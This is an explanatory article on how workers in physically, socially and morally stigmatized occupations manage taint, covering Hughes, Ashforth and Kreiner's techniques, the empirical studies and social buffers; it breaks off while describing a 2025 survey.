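# How workers in morally stigmatized industries manage the taint of their jobs

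## What is dirty work, and what makes a job morally tainted?

In sociology, dirty work is work that a substantial part of society regards as physically, socially or morally tainted. Examples include collecting refuse, digging graves, collecting debts, dealing cards in casinos and making cigarettes. The American sociologist Everett Hughes introduced the idea in the mid-twentieth century. Much of the research since then has tried to explain how people in these jobs keep a good opinion of themselves while others look down on their work. Taint management is everything that workers, managers and firms do to counter the stigma or make it less noticeable. A newer question, still open, is whether the people who train the most capable AI models now do dirty work.

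Moral taint is the discredit that attaches to a job because outsiders see it as sinful, harmful or deceptive. Outsiders can condemn harmless work, and they can overlook harmful work for generations, so taint alone does not show whether a job is wrong. Similarly, a justification can make a weapons engineer feel better whether or not it is true.

### Hughes and the work that good people hand over

Hughes, who taught for many years at the University of Chicago, asked the same questions about high-status and low-status occupations. Schneewind (2024) explains in *The Social Drama of Daily Work*, a manual that adapts his method for historians, that Hughes wanted to compare "the junk peddler and the professor" without mocking the professor or condescending to the peddler. His method rests on the assumption that what turns up in one occupation, even a minor or odd one, will turn up in some form in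 others.

In the essay "Work and the Self" (1951), later collected in *Men and Their Work* (1958), Hughes treated a job as a bundle of tasks, some of which are the dirty work of that trade. *Piecing Together the Meaning of "Dirty Work"* (Torelli, 2020) gathers his descriptions of these tasks. They may be "physically disgusting", be a "symbol of degradation, something that wounds one's dignity", or go against "the more heroic of our moral conceptions". Both surgeons and janitors have such tasks.

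Hughes (1962) used the phrase in a much darker sense in "Good People and Dirty Work". He had spent a semester at the university in Frankfurt in 1948, and the New Statesman (2021) traces the essay to a conversation he had with an architect there. He gave it as a public lecture at McGill University soon after the visit but did not publish it until 1962. In the meantime, a publisher rejected the book he hoped to make from his German field notes.

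Hughes's essay describes the persecution of the Jews as the most colossal piece of dirty work in history. The sociologist Bauman (1989) quotes the two questions Hughes drew from it: who actually carries out such work, and in what circumstances do other, "good" people allow them to do it? In the journalist Eyal Press's summary, in *American runs on ‘dirty work’* (2021), Hughes answered that many supposedly enlightened Germans had avoided asking questions because on some level they were not entirely displeased. The perpetrators held an "unconscious mandate" from their fellow citizens, who could then disown what the perpetrators did. Hughes thought every society had some version of this arrangement.

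Press finds dirty work in American prisons, slaughterhouses and drone warfare. One of his cases is Harriet Krzykowski, a mental health aide who earned $12 an hour in a Florida prison. She kept silent after a mentally ill prisoner, Darren Rainey, collapsed and died in a scalding shower that guards used as a punishment. Press holds the guards responsible, but he extends that responsibility to the governor, to a legislature that spent less per head on mental health than any other except Idaho's, and to the people who voted for them.

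An unconscious mandate is hard to test, because people may keep quiet out of approval, ignorance or fear, and an observer cannot easily tell which. Delegation itself is easier to show, since taxpayers fund prisons and shoppers buy meat. Workers can also point to this delegation as an obvious reply to their critics, who wanted the job done.

Two books of the 1960s supplied much of the remaining vocabulary. Erving Goffman's *Stigma* (1963) dealt with attributes, such as a prison record, that discredit a person and affect how others see everything else about them. Goffman also wrote about "passing", or hiding such an attribute to look like everyone else. The anthropologist Mary Douglas argued in *Purity and Danger* (1966) that people call a thing dirty when it turns up where, by their system of classification, it doesn't belong. The management scholars Ashforth and Kreiner, in *Contextualizing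 Dirty Work*, retell an observation from a 1960s hospital that fits Douglas's argument. The morgue attendant always took off his bloodstained gown before he entered the staff cafeteria, while surgeons often kept their bloodstained clothes on. People probably associated the blood on the attendant with death and the blood on the surgeons with saving lives.

### Physical, social and moral taint

In the 1990s, scholars returned to Hughes and asked how different sources of taint affect the ways workers cope (Slutskaya and Game, *Dirty Work*, 2023). The central article is Ashforth and Kreiner's *How can you do it?* (1999). Theories of identity suggested that people in stigmatized jobs would struggle to think well of themselves, but research showed that they mostly managed it. The article attributes this to strong workplace cultures, in which people change the meaning of the job (reframing), the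 standard for judging it (recalibrating) or the part of it they attend to (refocusing).

The same article divided taint into three kinds, and later researchers have largely kept the division.

- **Physical taint** comes from dirt, death or danger. Refuse collectors and firefighters carry it.
- **Social taint** comes from a servile position, such as a butler's, or from regular contact with people who are themselves stigmatized, such as an addiction counsellor's clients.
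- **Moral taint** comes from work that outsiders think sinful, or from methods they think deceptive, intrusive or confrontational. Exotic dancers and debt collectors carry it.

A single job can carry more than one kind of taint. People in many countries regard nursing as noble despite its physical taint. In Bangladesh, however, according to research that Ashforth and Kreiner cite, night shifts and physical contact with male strangers offend religious and cultural norms, and many people see nurses as morally equivalent to sex workers. Prostitution is the usual example of a job with all three taints.

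Taint also spreads from an employer to staff whose own tasks carry no stigma. The receptionist at a bail-bond agency is asked "how can you work there?" much as the bondsmen are, though less harshly. Disapproval of what an organization essentially is or sells is called core stigma.

### How much of the job, and how strongly

Hughes saw that almost every occupation includes some dirty work, so a further distinction is needed to separate an embalmer from an office manager who occasionally has to dismiss someone. *Identity Dynamics in Occupational Dirty Work* (Kreiner, Ashforth and Sluss, 2006) distinguishes occupations by the breadth and depth of their taint. Breadth is how much of the job is tainted, or how central the tainted part is to it. Depth is how strong the taint is and how directly the worker deals with it. Combining the two dimensions gives four types, shown here with an example occupation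 for each.

| Type of stigma | Breadth | Depth | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pervasive | High | High | Embalmer |
| Compartmentalized | Low | High | Newspaper reporter, who must sometimes question the newly bereaved |
| Diluted | High | Low | Used-car salesperson |
| Idiosyncratic | Low | Low | Office manager, who occasionally dismisses someone |

Kreiner and colleagues argued that people with a compartmentalized stigma are more likely to distance themselves from their occupation, while people with a pervasive one tend to feel ambivalent about it. A reporter can hate knocking on a widow's door and still love journalism, but an embalmer who rejects handling corpses has very little of the job left to identify with.

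### "More evil than necessary"

Breadth and depth describe how much taint a job carries. In *Dirty Work and Dirtier Work*, Ashforth and Kreiner (2014) argued that moral taint also differs in kind from physical and social taint. People tend to see physical and social dirty work as more necessary than evil, and moral dirty work as more evil than necessary. Most people who find emptying bins disgusting are glad that somebody does it, which gives refuse collectors a "necessity shield". Pawnbrokers mostly lack one, because much of the public doubts that society needs them or objects to how they make their money. Moral taint also reflects on a worker's character in a way that physical dirt does not, so Ashforth and Kreiner expected it to threaten workers' identity more seriously and to make them band together.

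People in morally tainted trades still claim that their work is necessary. In their other article on dirty work, Ashforth and Kreiner found that these trades rely heavily on the idea that they provide a critical service. Fewer outsiders accept this claim from them than from people in other kinds of dirty work. Some outsiders may be wrong to reject it, as a defence lawyer could argue with good reason.

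The best direct evidence on whether outsiders distinguish between physically, socially and morally tainted workers is an Italian experiment by Valtorta, Baldissarri and colleagues (2019), reported in *Dirty jobs and dehumanization of workers*. The researchers asked 33 students to name tainted occupations and kept the 27 that at least two students mentioned. Another 124 students each rated three of these occupations on scales from 1 to 7, answering for Italian society rather than for themselves. They rated how physically, socially and morally tainted the workers were, and how strongly people associated them with words for viruses ("contagion"), objects ("tool") and animals ("beast"). Using cluster analysis, a statistical method that groups similar cases, the researchers found four groups of occupations with similar taint ratings.

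| Group | Physical taint | Social taint | Moral taint | Virus words | Object words | Animal words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten jobs, including refuse collectors, butchers and gravediggers | 5.26 | 4.31 | 2.37 | 2.31 | 2.40 | 1.57 |
| Nine jobs, including waiters, secretaries and call-centre workers | 2.50 | 4.74 | 2.59 | 1.50 | 3.27 | 1.48 |
| Police detectives, debt collectors, customs officers, politicians, bankers, insurance agents and lawyers | 1.86 | 2.21 | 4.97 | 1.51 | 2.15 | 2.59 |
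| Prostitutes | 6.47 | 6.53 | 6.60 | 4.60 | 5.15 | 3.93 |

Leaving prostitutes aside, each kind of taint was associated with a different dehumanizing image: viruses for physically tainted workers, objects for socially tainted workers and animals for morally tainted workers. Physical and social taint overlapped a good deal, since people who handle dirt for a living usually also take orders. Moral taint overlapped little with either. It applied to bankers and lawyers, whose jobs are neither dirty nor servile and often pay well.

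The associations were mostly weak, with every average below the midpoint of 4 except those for prostitutes. The students reported that Italians associate bankers with beasts slightly more than they do waiters, but not strongly. Most of the participants were young women at one university. The virus words could also describe refuse as well as the person who collects it, although the result held when the researchers left out the four physically tainted jobs that people thought most exposed to viruses. Valtorta and colleagues took the separateness of the moral group as confirming the argument about evil and necessity. That goes further than their data, because nobody in the study rated how necessary any occupation was. They did show that people can distinguish moral taint from the other two kinds.

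### Who decides that a job is dirty

Ashforth and Kreiner hold that outsiders need not all see a job as tainted, and that a "critical mass" of them is enough to keep a stereotype going. The standard has to be loose because people agree about few jobs. People may also disapprove of a worker for reasons other than the job. The New Statesman relates that when the drone operator Heather Linebaugh described her work in the *Guardian* in 2013, critics on the right called her a traitor and critics on the left called her a war criminal. Only the charge from the left was a judgement on drone strikes, because the right was angry that she had spoken.

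Torelli, who studied caseworkers in Canadian homeless shelters, argues that work counts as dirty only when the people who do it call it dirty. But Torelli's fieldwork suggests that this definition would miss criticism that caseworkers had to live with whether or not they agreed with it. A representative of a community legal clinic dismissed the city's shelters as "a big business" within a "poverty industry", and a caseworker described being offended when people said that social workers did not want poverty fixed. Torelli is right that researchers should not assume shame where workers feel none, but taint management responds to outside disapproval, so the definition has to include it.

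Outsiders' views of which jobs are morally tainted also change over time. Actors were once considered tainted because they feigned emotion for a living, retailers because people thought them unscrupulous, and moneylenders because they charged interest. Ashforth and Kreiner link the softening of many such judgements to the spread of liberal values, which has made gambling in Macau and the marijuana business in the United States more acceptable. The same values have made child labour and the cruel treatment of livestock less acceptable. They call their discussion somewhat speculative, since few researchers have compared stigma across periods or countries.

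Specialization can also produce taint. Wen Shanshan, a doctoral student from a mid-sized Chinese city, said that pupils at her schools cleaned the classrooms and bathrooms themselves, and that nobody thought it especially degrading. At her university in Beijing, janitors did the cleaning. She felt guilty at first, but it gradually came to seem normal that cleaning was someone else's profession. Her experience is a small and harmless example of the delegation Hughes described.

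Single events can move opinion much faster. The recession of 2007 to 2009 stigmatized investment bankers, and the attacks of 11 September 2001 made American firefighters seem more heroic. Members of a trade also work to improve its reputation. During the twentieth century, American cosmetic surgeons founded professional bodies, standardized their practices and attached themselves to mainstream medicine. Tattooists promoted hygiene, came under state regulation and began to call their parlours studios. Both trades became more respectable, cosmetic surgery more so than tattooing.

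Change can come too slowly to help the individual worker. Psychologists describe the stigma of dirty work as "sticky" because it affects people outside work and can outlast the job. This is especially true when the taint is moral, because observers take the work as evidence about the person. Many workers therefore tell only some people what they do. Ashforth and Kreiner interviewed an exterminator who preferred business clothes to the company uniform when he treated office buildings, so that he could blend in, even though his job carried little moral stigma.

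## How do workers change the meaning of a stigmatized job?

An exterminator in a business suit can cross an office lobby without drawing remarks, but the suit doesn't improve his own opinion of the job. To improve it, he needs an account of what the work is and why somebody should do it. The standard theory of how workers arrive at such an account still comes from a 1999 article by Ashforth and Kreiner, which named reframing, recalibrating and refocusing.

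### From stigma to pride

The article examines why people in stigmatized jobs so often take pride in them. Social identity theory, a branch of social psychology, predicts the opposite. It holds that people take part of their self-image from the groups they belong to, including their occupation, so contempt for an occupation should hurt its members' self-image.

Ashforth and Kreiner argue that workers change the meaning of a stigmatized job as a group. Outsiders condemn the whole occupation, so its members face the same threat. That gives them a reason to stick together, and they develop a strong culture. This culture includes an occupational ideology, a shared set of beliefs about what the work is and why it matters, which workers use to give the "dirt" a different meaning. They also learn to compare themselves with people who make them look good, and to give critics' opinions less weight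 than supporters'. As a result, they still esteem the job even though outsiders have not changed their minds. On this account, new recruits seldom have to work out a defence of their work alone, because their colleagues already have one.

Workers build much of this ideology from things their society already admires. In their later article on context, Ashforth and Kreiner listed the main themes as masculinity, critical service, self-sacrifice and heroism, achievement, and rewards. They cite a study comparing American firefighters and correctional officers, who deal with roughly similar amounts of dirt. Firefighters have the better reputation, and the study's researchers thought this was partly because people associate firefighting with masculine heroism and prison work with caregiving. Both groups preferred tasks that suited a tougher image. Firefighters liked fires better than medical calls,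 and officers would rather run the disciplinary unit than supervise visits.

According to *Dirty work as seriality*, Mills, Drew and Gassaway also linked stigma to a strong culture, reporting that dirty workers build one whether their job has high or low prestige. But people who rarely see a colleague, such as domestic workers, use the same techniques. *Coping with dirty work* (Soral, Pati and colleagues, 2022) combined 39 qualitative studies of how workers cope with stigma, including two about European domestic workers. Some of these women took pride in their cleaning skills and their clients' gratitude. A close work group may help, but it does not seem to be essential.

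### Reframing

Ashforth and Kreiner distinguished two ways workers change the meaning of the tainted part of their job. Infusing gives that part a positive value, while neutralizing only cancels its negative value.

Care work has some clear cases of infusing. Nurses and other carers have described helping incontinent residents as "dignity work", according to *Challenging aged care stigma through communication* (Manchha, Tann and colleagues, 2025). They recast the task that outsiders find most repellent as the one that matters most to the resident. In Denmark, homecare workers began to see themselves as coaches after their work shifted to a rehabilitation approach. The approach also changed the job's goals, so the word "coach" probably reflected a real change in the role. Veterinary technicians, who help to put animals down, say they give sick pets a peaceful death.

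Workers who neutralize the stigma make a smaller claim. In one of the studies that Soral and colleagues collected, butchers thought of killing animals as a stage in food processing, which made the killing less horrifying but not admirable. Staff in the social-responsibility departments of Japanese companies, whose colleagues considered their tasks useless, resorted to the phrase *shoganai*, "it can't be helped". Someone who says this no longer defends the task and only denies having a choice about it.

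Neutralizing overlaps with an older theory of delinquency. In "Techniques of Neutralization" (1957), the American sociologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza argued that young offenders mostly accept society's rules but excuse themselves for breaking them. They do this by denying responsibility, denying that anyone was hurt, saying the victim deserved it, condemning their critics, or appealing to loyalties such as friendship. The first three are close to what Ashforth and Kreiner meant by neutralizing, whereas an appeal to loyalty can come closer to infusing.

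### Recalibrating

A new standard of judgement can change how large a feature of the job seems, or how good it seems.

Workers can argue that the stigmatized tasks make up less of the job than outsiders think. In the study by Manchha and colleagues, a 24-year-old nurse was angry when her friends asked why she did a job that was all human waste and "adult babysitting". She answered, "There is more to working in aged care than incontinence and dementia". She admitted that the work included both but disputed how much of it they made up. Workers can also give more weight to a good feature. British taxi drivers pointed out that they took passengers all the way home, while other transport left them at a station, and some thought of themselves as "heroes" because of this.

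Workers can change the value of a feature of their job by judging it by a different standard, without making the feature seem smaller or larger. American janitors often work alone. This is a drawback if the job is judged by companionship, but some janitors welcomed the isolation because nobody was watching over them. Even danger could help men who cleaned abandoned public housing in high-crime areas of Britain and the United States think well of their work.

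### Refocusing

Refuse collectors who refocus on the untainted parts of their job compare working in the fresh air with working at an office desk. Other workers in Soral and colleagues' collection mentioned flexible hours, time off, medical cover, or the chance to see cities they would never otherwise have visited. Many talked about supporting their families.

None of this answers the people who disapprove of the work. If a worker in a morally tainted trade says that the hours suit her, she has neither admitted nor denied that the trade does harm, so the objection is still unanswered the next time somebody raises it.

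Refocusing can comfort a worker even when she cannot change society's opinion of her job. Soral and colleagues explain why with self-affirmation theory, which the psychologist Claude Steele proposed in 1988. Steele argued that people want to see themselves as good and competent overall. When something threatens one part of that self-image, they can restore the whole by thinking about another part, without dealing with the threat. For example, a worker can remind herself that she is a good mother or an excellent cleaner. If Steele was right, refocusing should be especially useful when the criticism is hard to answer.

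### A lawyer with a guilty client

Ashforth and Kreiner give the defence attorney as an example of dirty work with high prestige. Suppose a lawyer wins an acquittal for a client she is sure committed a violent assault. Critics say she helped a guilty man escape punishment. She could reply with any of the techniques.

| Technique | What she might say | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Reframing by infusing | "Making the state prove every case protects innocent people too." | Evidence that defending guilty people does little for innocent ones, or that her tactics went further than this protection requires |
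| Reframing by neutralizing | "The jury decides who is guilty. I present one side." | Signs that she steered the jury wrong, for instance by making an honest witness look like a liar |
| Recalibrating size | "Hardly any of my clients are guilty and go free." | A count of her cases, or a single acquittal with terrible consequences |
| Recalibrating value | "Judge a trial by whether it was fair." | An argument that the outcome matters as well, above all to the victim |
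| Refocusing | "The cases are fascinating and I like my colleagues." | Boring cases or bad colleagues, but nothing about the client or the victim |

Her replies need different kinds of checking. Researchers could study whether strong defence work restrains the police and prosecutors, and anyone with her files could count the acquittals. Whether a fair procedure matters more than a just result is a moral question that can't be settled from files. The remark about fascinating cases may be true but irrelevant to the criticism.

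Lawyers change the meaning of stigmatized work in more than one way. *The Ethics of Cause Lawyering* (Etienne, 2005) lists the motives of American criminal defence lawyers, including procedural fairness, reform of the criminal justice system, giving the defendant a voice, and the support of colleagues. A lawyer who cites fairness is infusing the defence of guilty people with value, while one who cites colleagues is refocusing on a part of the job that is not stigmatized. In a British study of barristers who take rape cases, some also refocused, by valuing difficult cases for what they learned from them.

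An ideology that satisfies public defenders may put other people off. *Five Faces of the Public Defender* discusses these American lawyers, whom the state pays to represent poor defendants, often on very small budgets. The most zealous say they serve the client alone, with no concern for guilt or innocence and little for victims. This feeds the stigma, and they cannot easily rebut a criticism they largely agree with. The article suggests that they acknowledge the other roles they often play, several of which directly benefit people other than their clients. In Ashforth and Kreiner's terms, this would be recalibrating, because zealous advocacy would remain but look like a smaller part of the job.

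The argument about protecting innocent people may well be sound, in which case the lawyer's comfort is a by-product of being right. But people use the same techniques for much worse work. Soral and colleagues' collection includes interviews with twelve members of a Colombian paramilitary group, and the group used all three. The men took pride in guarding civilians by driving out guerrillas (infusing), although paramilitaries in Colombia killed civilians in very large numbers. Some of those who only assisted the violence set themselves apart from those who carried it out (neutralizing). The men also valued the combat techniques they had learned (refocusing).

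### Statements that fit two categories

The three techniques are easier to separate in theory than in interviews. Manchha and colleagues describe the nurse's answer about incontinence and dementia as akin to recalibrating or refocusing, and don't choose between the two. Soral and colleagues treat the taxi drivers' pride in door-to-door service as reframing, although it also makes a small feature of the job seem large. They classify the janitors' isolation as refocusing, but it could equally be classified as a change of value.

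Infusing and recalibrating value are especially hard to tell apart, because both turn a bad feature into a good one. A carer who calls a task "dignity work" might see the task itself differently, or she might have stopped judging it by how clean it is and started judging it by what it does for the resident. A researcher probably cannot tell which from her words alone.

A rougher but more useful distinction is whether the worker says anything about the tainted part of the job. If she does, she is reframing or recalibrating, and a critic can argue with her. A worker who talks only about something else is refocusing. Some cases are still hard to classify. People had asked one 50-year-old care worker whether she was mad to wipe bottoms for poor pay. She said this did not affect how she felt, since residents "did not ask to get old". Manchha and colleagues likened this to refocusing and classed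 her among the workers who did not challenge the stigma, but her remark about the residents looks like the start of a defence of the work.

### How well the evidence supports the theory

Ashforth and Kreiner built their theory from other people's published ethnographies and shaped it to fit them, so those studies can illustrate the theory but not test it.

Most later research is also qualitative. Soral and colleagues selected 39 articles, published between 2010 and 2021, from 668 search results in seven databases. The samples ranged from 199 American janitors to a single British funeral director. These studies are strong evidence that people in very different jobs talk in the ways Ashforth and Kreiner described.

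Soral and colleagues' collection of studies cannot show how often such talk succeeds, because they excluded studies that described stigma without describing how workers coped with it. They coded the original researchers' conclusions, not the raw interviews, and a researcher who knows the three techniques is likely to find them. The 39 articles also may not cover 39 separate groups of workers. Two articles by the same two researchers each report on 21 exotic dancers, and two others report on 21 British street cleaners and refuse collectors.

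Soral and colleagues also proposed that a sense of purpose, good working conditions or a valued skill would bring lasting relief, while humour or a manager's compliment would bring only short relief. They expected workers in prestigious jobs to draw on the conditions of the job, and workers in low-prestige jobs to draw more on personal strengths. They tested none of these ideas, and they concede that the studies showed no clear difference by prestige. Their argument about prestige is also not quite consistent, because they report that only workers in prestigious jobs coped by using their knowledge, but then list knowledge among the things that workers in low-prestige jobs will rely on.

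Another weakness is that researchers have mostly studied the workers' side. Galazka and Wallace (2023), in *Challenging the ‘dirty worker’—‘clean client’ dichotomy*, found 143 empirical articles that used dirty work as a main idea, but set aside 78 because they paid little or no attention to how clients affect the worker's experience. They attribute this partly to social identity theory, which directs attention to the worker's own group. Without asking clients, researchers cannot tell whether clients despised the work at all.

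The most direct quantitative test so far is Manchha and colleagues' 2025 study of 184 aged care workers, recruited online and mostly in Britain and the United States. The workers first completed questionnaires on psychological distress and on internalized stigma, meaning how much less they thought of themselves because of their job. They then wrote about how society's view of aged care affected their thoughts and feelings. The researchers sorted the answers by whether the writer challenged the stigma, for example by calling the work important, or only repeated it.

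Ninety-five workers (52%) challenged the stigma. Their internalized stigma averaged 3.21 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 3.70 for the other workers, a difference of about half a standard deviation. Their distress averaged 1.86 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.16 for the others, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation.

These results fit the theory, but they do not show that challenging the stigma made anyone feel better. Workers who already felt well may have found it easier to argue back, and a decent employer could both improve workers' mood and make them more likely to challenge the stigma. The question also asked how stigma affected people, so a worker who replied honestly that it hurt her would tend to be counted as not challenging it, and would also score high on internalized stigma. The study had too few answers to test which kinds of challenge went with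 better health. And the taint of aged care is mainly physical and social, so the results may not apply to work that people consider immoral.

Nearly half of the workers did not challenge the stigma, which is hard to explain with a theory that colleagues supply a ready answer. *Identity Dynamics in Occupational Dirty Work* accounts for this by adding system justification theory, according to which people at the bottom of a social order often come to accept the beliefs that keep them there. Among the workers who did challenge the stigma, the largest group of recurring answers, 25 of them, praised the dedication of care workers, while 17 stressed that the work was essential. This surprised the researchers because earlier writers had assumed that workers add value to a job mainly by pointing to its usefulness to society.

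Pride is also far from universal in other surveys. The University of Florida describes research in which 34% of participants in one study reported shame and lower self-respect because of past dirty jobs, and 53% of workers had hidden or misrepresented such jobs. Safety+Health's *Shaking off perceptions of ‘dirty work’ can aid employee well-being* reports a survey of 250 American and British workers in which dirty work was associated with burnout. The effect on job satisfaction was weaker among people who care little about what others think, according to the University of Cincinnati's *UC study says to ‘shake it off’ when faced with workplace stigma* (2025). However, everyone in that survey had first said they considered their own work dirty. A butcher who had completely reframed his job might well have said he didn't, which would have excluded exactly the kind of person the theory describes.

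Ashforth and Kreiner noted that these techniques often fail to persuade people outside the job. A housecleaner may say that she gives parents more time with their children, and the parents may still look down on her. In *The catch-22 of countering a moral occupational stigma in employee-customer interactions* (2021), Mikolon, Alavi and Reynders compared how well two tactics worked for salespeople, whom many customers expect to be dishonest. Some salespeople cited satisfied past customers, which the researchers counted as a form of reframing, and others claimed to be more honest than their competitors.

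In a summary for Imperial College London, Mikolon reports that in the first study, which covered nearly 130,000 fashion-shop transactions over a year, salespeople who relied more on past customers sold more. In a second study, across several industries, customers saw salespeople who cited past customers as less immoral and those who compared themselves with their peers as more immoral. An online experiment with hypothetical purchases showed the same pattern for sales, and both effects were larger where the stigma was already stronger. But citing a happy customer is a narrow kind of reframing, and it gives the listener some evidence about the salesperson. A weapons engineer or a defence lawyer usually has no satisfied customer whose word would reassure a critic.

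## How do colleagues and family protect workers from stigma?

Workers who cannot win over their critics can still spend time with people who accept them. A social buffer is a group, usually colleagues or family, whose acceptance protects a worker from outside disapproval. Buffers are the social half of Ashforth and Kreiner's theory. Colleagues pass on beliefs that give the job a better meaning and influence whose opinions of the job a worker takes seriously.

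### How a group shields its members

Colleagues can make a job seem ordinary by treating it as ordinary. Ashforth and Kreiner describe funeral homes where morticians are solemn in front of the bereaved but joke, sing and argue about politics in the preparation room, which is kept locked. The joking may calm people who would otherwise find the task unnerving.

Shared language and routines can have a similar effect. In operating rooms, they help surgical teams look calmly at organs, blood and pus. But when surgeons watched, outside the operating room, a film about draining pus-filled sores, they looked away in disgust like anyone else. The operating room had apparently suppressed their disgust, though having a job to do probably helped too.

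*Sexuality, Masculinity, and Taint Management Among Firefighters and Correctional Officers* (Tracy and Scott, 2006), mentioned earlier, gives the fullest comparison of a strong buffer against stigma with a weak one. Scott observed two city fire departments in the western United States for 99 hours and conducted 20 formal interviews. Tracy spent 171 hours on research in a county jail and a women's prison, including 22 formal interviews. The two groups handle similar dirt, but correctional officers also carry moral taint because outsiders suspect them of cruelty.

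The firefighters cooked, ate and joked together, and they had their own jargon. Their training used the name "Mrs. Smith" for the ideal caller, who is helpless and grateful. They had obscene nicknames for the ambulance but none for the fire engine. Fewer than 10% of their emergency calls involved fire, yet one firefighter said that the crew would discuss a long medical call for a minute and a burning dumpster for an hour and a half. By talking this way, they maintained an image of the job that rarely matched their daily work.

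Some of the correctional officers joked at their own expense, and one smiled with satisfaction when a colleague introduced him as "the most-hated officer". Taking an insult may make a man on a factory floor look tough to his workmates, but the officers mostly worked alone among inmates, with few colleagues around to admire them. The joke also repeated the public's charge that they were brutal.

### Why moral taint should draw workers together

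Because moral taint reflects on a worker's character, Ashforth and Kreiner expect morally tainted workers to rely on one another more than other dirty workers do. They also expect them to have a stronger sense of being a distinct group ("entitativity"). The stigma applies to everyone in the trade, which gives its members something in common. And since the public mostly doesn't see these trades as necessary, fellow members may be the only people willing to vouch for a worker.

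Ashforth and Kreiner offered this as a set of propositions for others to test. The correctional officers fit it poorly, since they had more moral taint than the firefighters but a weaker group culture. Tracy and Scott concluded that moral taint is the hardest kind to manage, especially for people who work alone and have few chances to build a shared defence. Workers evidently do not develop a protective group culture just because they need one, and Swedish arms workers had none either.

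National culture may also matter. Ashforth and Kreiner had almost no comparative research to draw on, but they suggest that workers in collectivist countries such as Taiwan are more inclined to respond together when their group is threatened, while Americans and Australians more often rely on private beliefs or avoid outsiders.

Families protect workers from stigma less reliably than colleagues do. They are most likely to help where they share the workers' view of the trade, as in a mining town or a fishing village. In North Carolina, school districts in counties that grew a lot of tobacco were less likely to ban tobacco in schools, which suggests that whole communities can come to see a local industry as normal. The same can happen when one ethnic group dominates an occupation and its members socialize mainly with each other. Elsewhere, relatives may agree with the critics. Many of the correctional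 officers said that friends and family thought of them as different or deviant.

### Whose opinion counts

Colleagues and family protect workers partly through social weighting, in which workers give some people's opinions more weight than others'. Workers do this by condemning the people who condemn them, crediting the people who support them, and comparing themselves with a group that is worse off.

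Condemning a critic means finding a reason to ignore her, such as her ignorance, prejudice or hypocrisy. The correctional officers complained that the public imagined them as uneducated brutes who beat prisoners. Since few people have seen the inside of a prison, officers could attribute this view to ignorance. They found it harder to dismiss the police, who know the criminal justice system and who, officers said, regarded them as "glorified babysitters". Tracy and Scott judged insults from within law enforcement to be at least as damaging as those from the public. Condemning a critic also doesn't answer the criticism, because an ignorant or hypocritical person can still be right.

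The firefighters had plenty of supporters and sought them out. Alarms from street-corner call boxes were nearly always false, and the crews found them disappointing. After one, the crew Scott was riding with drove past its own station to a district of bars and restaurants. The driver rang the brass bell at groups of attractive women, who waved back. He later said the crew did this on at least one false alarm per shift. When Tracy and Scott asked firefighters what they liked most about the work, almost all mentioned riding on the truck in public view. This may be one reason the crews took the truck to medical calls that a small ambulance could have handled.

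Some of the firefighters knew that the public admired an image of them. One said that people saw them as heroic icons, but not necessarily because of the job itself. Supporters can know as little about a job as critics do, but workers have less reason to complain about supporters' ignorance.

The officers compared themselves with the inmates, some of whom they called "scum of the earth". One officer reminded herself that people had to work hard to get into prison. Firefighters spoke with similar contempt of homeless people who called for an ambulance. Tracy and Scott treat blaming the client as a separate technique, missing from the 1999 theory, because it shifts responsibility for the mess onto the client as well as making the worker feel superior.

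Clients can suffer for this. Scott watched one crew answer two calls less than an hour apart, neither especially serious. The first caller appeared to be a homeless drug user with a wounded hand, who believed spiders were coming out of it. The firefighters shouted at him, cleaned and bandaged the wound, refused to take him to hospital and told him to walk to a clinic. The second was a woman in her sixties who had fainted in a luxury apartment and already felt better. The same firefighter who had shouted at the man spent at least five minutes explaining her options and offered to take her to hospital.

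The crew suspected the man of inventing a symptom to get a ride, so the two calls alone are weak evidence. But Scott had also seen poor callers with the same symptoms as the woman get worse treatment than she did. In the jail and prison, Tracy occasionally saw officers pretend not to hear inmates' requests or slam cell doors on purpose. Tracy and Scott say such contempt may backfire, because outsiders already associate officers with inmates, so lowering inmates' standing also lowers that of officers.

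### Why buffers are imperfect

Colleagues can reduce the effect of outsiders' opinions but cannot eliminate it. Ashforth and Kreiner point out that workers who rely mainly on one another partly withdraw from other people whose company might do them good. Tracy's earlier article on the jail and prison, *The construction of correctional officers*, describes withdrawal, paranoia and an "us-them" mentality among the staff.

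Stigma is also hard to manage because workers belong to the society that judges them. A casino dealer may have grown up with parents who thought gambling was wrong, and she may still half agree with them. *Identity Dynamics in Occupational Dirty Work* therefore attributes a worker's attachment to a stigmatized job to two opposing influences. Her occupation encourages identification, in which the job becomes part of who she is, while society encourages disidentification, in which she defines herself partly by not being that sort of person. If both influences are strong, she may identify and disidentify with the job at once, which Kreiner, Ashforth and Sluss call ambivalence.

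Embalmers are likely to feel ambivalent about their occupation. They face strong disapproval, but because it threatens their whole trade, they have good reason to build a common defence, which encourages them to identify with the work. Only a small part of a newspaper reporter's job is tainted, so reporters have less need to unite around it. Each reporter therefore faces the disapproval with less help and is likely to distance themselves from the occupation. Where the taint is weak and occasional, as with an office manager, little stops a worker from identifying with the job, and group defences matter less.

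*How do Clean Workers Cope with Dignity Violations and Idiosyncratic Stigma?* (2019) uses a survey and 34 interviews to study British business-school lecturers whose contracts cover only teaching. People outside the university respected their work, but the lecturers felt that colleagues who did research looked down on it. They coped mainly by stressing what they personally got from the job, such as autonomy, meaning and the chance to learn, although some also disparaged research and the people who did it. Like the correctional officers whom the police despised, these lecturers were stigmatized by people who might have protected them.

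Survey evidence also suggests that society's influence is often the stronger one. Waterwall, McMillan and Grubb (2022), in *Abracadabra, Making the Visible Less Visible*, surveyed 329 working adults in the United States. Those who reported dirtier work identified less with their occupation and were less satisfied with their jobs. These associations were weaker among dirty workers who felt invisible at work, which may mean that staying out of sight protects people who lack a supportive group. However, the survey could not detect ambivalence because it measured identification on a single scale, with statements such as "I am a proud member of this occupation". A worker who was both proud and ashamed might have scored the same as one who didn't care.

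### Workers who care less what others think

Some people may need less protection because outside opinion troubles them less. Scott Dust, Sodiq Babatunde and Ben Fagan tested this in 2025 with the survey of British and American workers mentioned earlier. Of the 632 people on a recruitment website who called their work dirty, 292 completed a questionnaire about dirty tasks and emotional exhaustion, the drained feeling at the centre of burnout. Four weeks later, 250 of them answered a second questionnaire about their satisfaction and their self-consciousness, or how much they worried about what others thought of them. The main analysis covered 234 workers.

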